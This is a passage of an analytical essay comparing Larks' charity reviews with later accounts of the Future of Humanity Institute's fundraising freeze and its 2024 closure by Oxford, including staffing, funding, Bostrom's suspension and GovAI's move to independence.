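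Larks was stricter with MIRI. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new results secret, and after many years of donating to it, he stopped because of its "lack of disclosure". MIRI still told him how much it spent and how much it had in reserve. FHI published its research but not its accounts, and in 2018 and 2019 he did not hold this against it in the same way. That makes sense because he judged organisations by their papers, and he could assess FHI's research without its accounts but could not assess MIRI's secret research from its budget. Still, he had set out to compare research with budgets, and without FHI's budget he could not say whether its research was good value.

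By 2021 he had become less tolerant of missing information. In his encoded explanation of where he was giving that year, he ruled out some groups for poor disclosure but didn't name them. FHI was probably one of them, since he had just complained that its lack of disclosure made it very difficult to assess, but MIRI would also fit the description.

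## What FHI's closure revealed about the earlier reviews

Larks reported the ban on FHI's fundraising in his last review, in December 2021, but gave no starting date. FHI supplied one in April 2024, in a short statement that replaced its website. The institute said it had faced growing "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

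### From the freeze to the closure

Anders Sandberg, who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). He put FHI's peak at around 40 staff, just before the pandemic. FHI favoured contracts of two or three years, and he estimated that it offered an extension to about 30% of the people it hired. An institute that works this way shrinks quickly unless it keeps hiring. According to Sandberg, the freeze caused FHI to lose lead researchers and especially junior ones.

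The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a history published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2024. He dated the hiring freeze to late 2020 and reported that FHI could sometimes negotiate an exception. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. That month Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations jobs and sometimes worked 22-hour days, left FHI. The faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. FHI also lost the ability to update its own website that year.

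In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology and a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence, after hearing that a critic was about to release the email. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. In August the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. The email can't explain the freeze, which began more than two years before the email became public. Bostrom told Ough that he had asked the university whether the email played any part in the closure, and that it said no. But the suspension left FHI without anyone to negotiate for it. Staff wanted to know where the institute stood, but the university reportedly would not discuss it with them because that was a matter for the director.

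Senior staff considered several ways to save FHI: handing its management to a chief executive, joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university or moving to the Faculty of Physics. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and Ough reports that they suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the move to Physics. In March 2024 a university IT worker told a researcher that FHI was closing and that he would have to return his computer.

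### Competing explanations

Oxford has explained the least. In a statement printed by the Oxford Times, a spokesperson said that the university regularly considers how best to structure its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied with the same statement. Several former staff thought relations had worsened when a new chair of the faculty arrived in 2018, but he declined to comment.

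According to Bostrom, Oxford gave him a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. This is plausible, since FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and grants and new staff both create administrative work. But it doesn't explain why the freeze came in 2020, or why FHI's large grants could not have paid for more administrators.

Bostrom told the Guardian that a pressure to conform had set in and that FHI suffered "a death by bureaucracy". Sandberg described the final years similarly. His best-known example is a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account, even though both the funder and the university had already approved it.

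Pablo (2024) posted the final report on the Effective Altruism Forum, where former staff discussed it in the comments. Carrick Flynn confirmed that the 308 emails had been his, and wrote that FHI died "because Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at FHI for four years, well before the freeze, thought Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty was probably the biggest single cause of the outcome. Both men were also defending their own work. Flynn had spent years fighting the bureaucracy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh believed he had partly repaired the relationship during his time there.

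Sandberg, who had been at FHI since 2006, also had an obvious stake, and he warned readers that his history would not be unbiased. His admissions are the most convincing part of the history for that reason. He wrote that FHI had not invested enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it had several times made serious missteps with other parts of Oxford. He also thought it had partly failed to build the internal structure that a larger organisation needs. In a personal blog post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, he compared Oxford to a coral reef and FHI to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

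Ough had worked for neither side, but he relied heavily on FHI's people because Oxford would not answer his questions. He still found plenty that FHI had done to annoy the university. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and FHI once forgot to cancel a guest's SIM card, leaving the faculty with the bill. These lapses are too small to explain a freeze on their own. A deeper problem was that the faculty valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI cared more about new ideas that might improve the world. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received.

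*The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a longer version of the history that Bostrom hosts on his website, included harsher criticism. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, said Bostrom's autocratic leadership had overridden the signs that something was wrong. She also thought much of FHI's research was low quality.

Two facts in the chapter suggest that the faculty's rules alone did not cause the closure. The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty and was still open when Ough wrote. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford also announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy, with an entirely new staff. Ough assumed Oxford had designed the lab to replace FHI. If he was right, the university still wanted work on the subject but preferred other people to do it. Oxford has not said so, and a new lab may need much less administration than FHI did.

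On this evidence, both sides probably contributed to the breakdown. Nobody has explained what prompted the freeze in 2020, and accounts differ on who imposed it. FHI and Sandberg named the faculty, while Larks and Ough attributed it to the university. The difference matters because FHI might have ended a dispute with one faculty by moving to another.

### Money, talent and permission to hire

In December 2020 Larks wrote that FHI seemed short of talent rather than money. He was right that it wasn't short of money. Sandberg said that the donation behind Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was the largest in the faculty's history at the time, and that much of the grant was never spent. He put the grant at £13.3 million, whereas Larks had reported $13.4 million. The numbers are so close that one may have the wrong currency. An anonymous commenter under Pablo's post estimated that FHI had at least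 £10 million in the bank in 2020, but cited only Sandberg's passage about the grant, which doesn't include that figure.

Larks was less right about talent, though the shortage was real. Sandberg recalled that FHI's job advertisements attracted great interest, but that many candidates had narrow interests and little desire to connect their work with other people's. FHI started its Research Scholars Programme in 2018 to remedy this. But the faculty already had limited capacity to process new hires, and FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. Once the freeze began, finding good candidates was no longer enough to make hires.

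A forecasting project shows how FHI could have talent and money and still be unable to proceed. Jan Kulveit of FHI had led a team that forecast the first wave of covid, and he wanted to extend its work to the whole world and warn of a possible second wave. He told Ough that he had the best forecasters, and a philanthropic funder had offered to pay. But the expansion never happened, because the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

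Larks' mistake probably made little difference to donors in December 2020, because more money would not have solved FHI's hiring problem, whether it lacked good candidates or permission to hire them. The mistake mattered more to readers looking for a job, who could have taken a shortage of talent as a reason to apply.

### The expected return of fundraising

A year later Larks wrote that FHI had enough money to last until fundraising resumed, which FHI expected in early 2022. None of the later accounts mentions fundraising resuming. FHI gave no end date for the freeze in its closing statement, and by mid-2022 it was losing staff it could not easily replace. The freeze may have had exceptions for fundraising, as it did for hiring. Ough describes great excitement that summer about Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was planning huge donations to causes like FHI's. FHI staff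 were among those who travelled to the Bahamas to see his group. His business collapsed that autumn, and Ough does not say whether FHI received anything from him.

The other half of the remark was more accurate. FHI left a large part of its biggest grant unspent, and nobody has suggested that it closed because it ran out of money. Larks had also made clear that the return to fundraising was only an expectation.

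But Larks did not report an important departure that FHI's leaders knew about. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021, four months before the review. In his resignation letter, which he later showed to Ough, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with Oxford. He sent the letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some allies of the institute. Someone else passed it on to the faculty, which Bostrom thought set FHI back by about a year in its dealings with the administration.

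Larks asked organisations about departures, and FHI told him nothing. News of Cotton-Barratt's resignation might have been more useful to donors than a budget, because it would have raised the question of whether FHI could repair its relationship with the people who controlled its hiring. A budget would have shown that FHI had money, which Larks had already guessed.

### What belonging to a university protects

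In 2016 Larks suggested that belonging to a university might protect a charity from financial mismanagement. The accounts of the closure don't contradict this. Nobody alleges that FHI lost or misused a grant, and the worst financial lapse Ough reports is the forgotten SIM card.

Larks was thinking of lost or stolen money, but the closure revealed a different risk. Oxford controlled whether FHI could hire, ask for donations and, in the end, continue to exist. An independent charity has more freedom to use its money, but it can also lose that money more easily, as the 2009 theft from MIRI showed. A university can at least return unspent money to the donor or agree a new use for it. None of these accounts explains what happened to the rest of FHI's grant.

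### GovAI after Oxford

When GovAI left in 2021, Larks saw only one drawback, a possible loss of prestige. Sandberg later wrote that GovAI, which had become FHI's largest team, left to escape restrictions the faculty's administration had imposed. Larks had described the reason more mildly, as a wish for operational independence.

The benefits of leaving Oxford appeared quickly. In its annual report for 2021, GovAI highlighted greater flexibility in hiring, fundraising, managing operations and developing programmes. It planned to explore an annual conference and research prizes. Sandberg considered GovAI a great success as an independent organisation, and in 2025 Ough credited it with helping to shape how society manages AI. Most of this praise comes from GovAI itself or from a former colleague, and none of it measures prestige. Still, GovAI outlived FHI, and nobody has pointed to a serious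 cost that Larks missed.

He was also right to take prestige seriously, since attachment to the Oxford name helped keep FHI from leaving the university as GovAI had. In the comments under Pablo's post, Cotton-Barratt suggested that FHI at first gained prestige from Oxford and later gave back more than it had received. If the same was true of GovAI, it left when it needed the university's name less than a new group would have.

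### What could be known in 2021

In December 2021, the ban on fundraising was much weaker evidence that Oxford would close FHI than it seems in hindsight. FHI expected the ban to end soon, and its hiring freeze could have looked like an ordinary way to save money, since many universities had stopped hiring during the pandemic. Larks reported the ban more than two years before the closure, but he did not predict that FHI would close, and what he had learned gave him little reason to.

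Larks had reported the fundraising freeze on the forum, but the news does not seem to have spread widely. In April 2024 the philosopher Richard Chappell commented under Pablo's post on the same forum that he was shocked to hear of the freeze. Another commenter there had thought FHI had an endowment large enough to keep it going indefinitely.

FHI's staff had seen the danger earlier. A former member told Ough about a brainstorming exercise in 2019, in which staff listed threats to the institute in a shared Google document and voted on them. The document was private, so Larks could not have read it. Many suggested some form of administrative trouble, and some mentioned a hiring freeze. One person worried that too much of FHI's research stayed in private Google documents and so had little influence, which was close to Larks' own complaint about the field. That suggestion got ten votes, and no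 other got more than fifteen.
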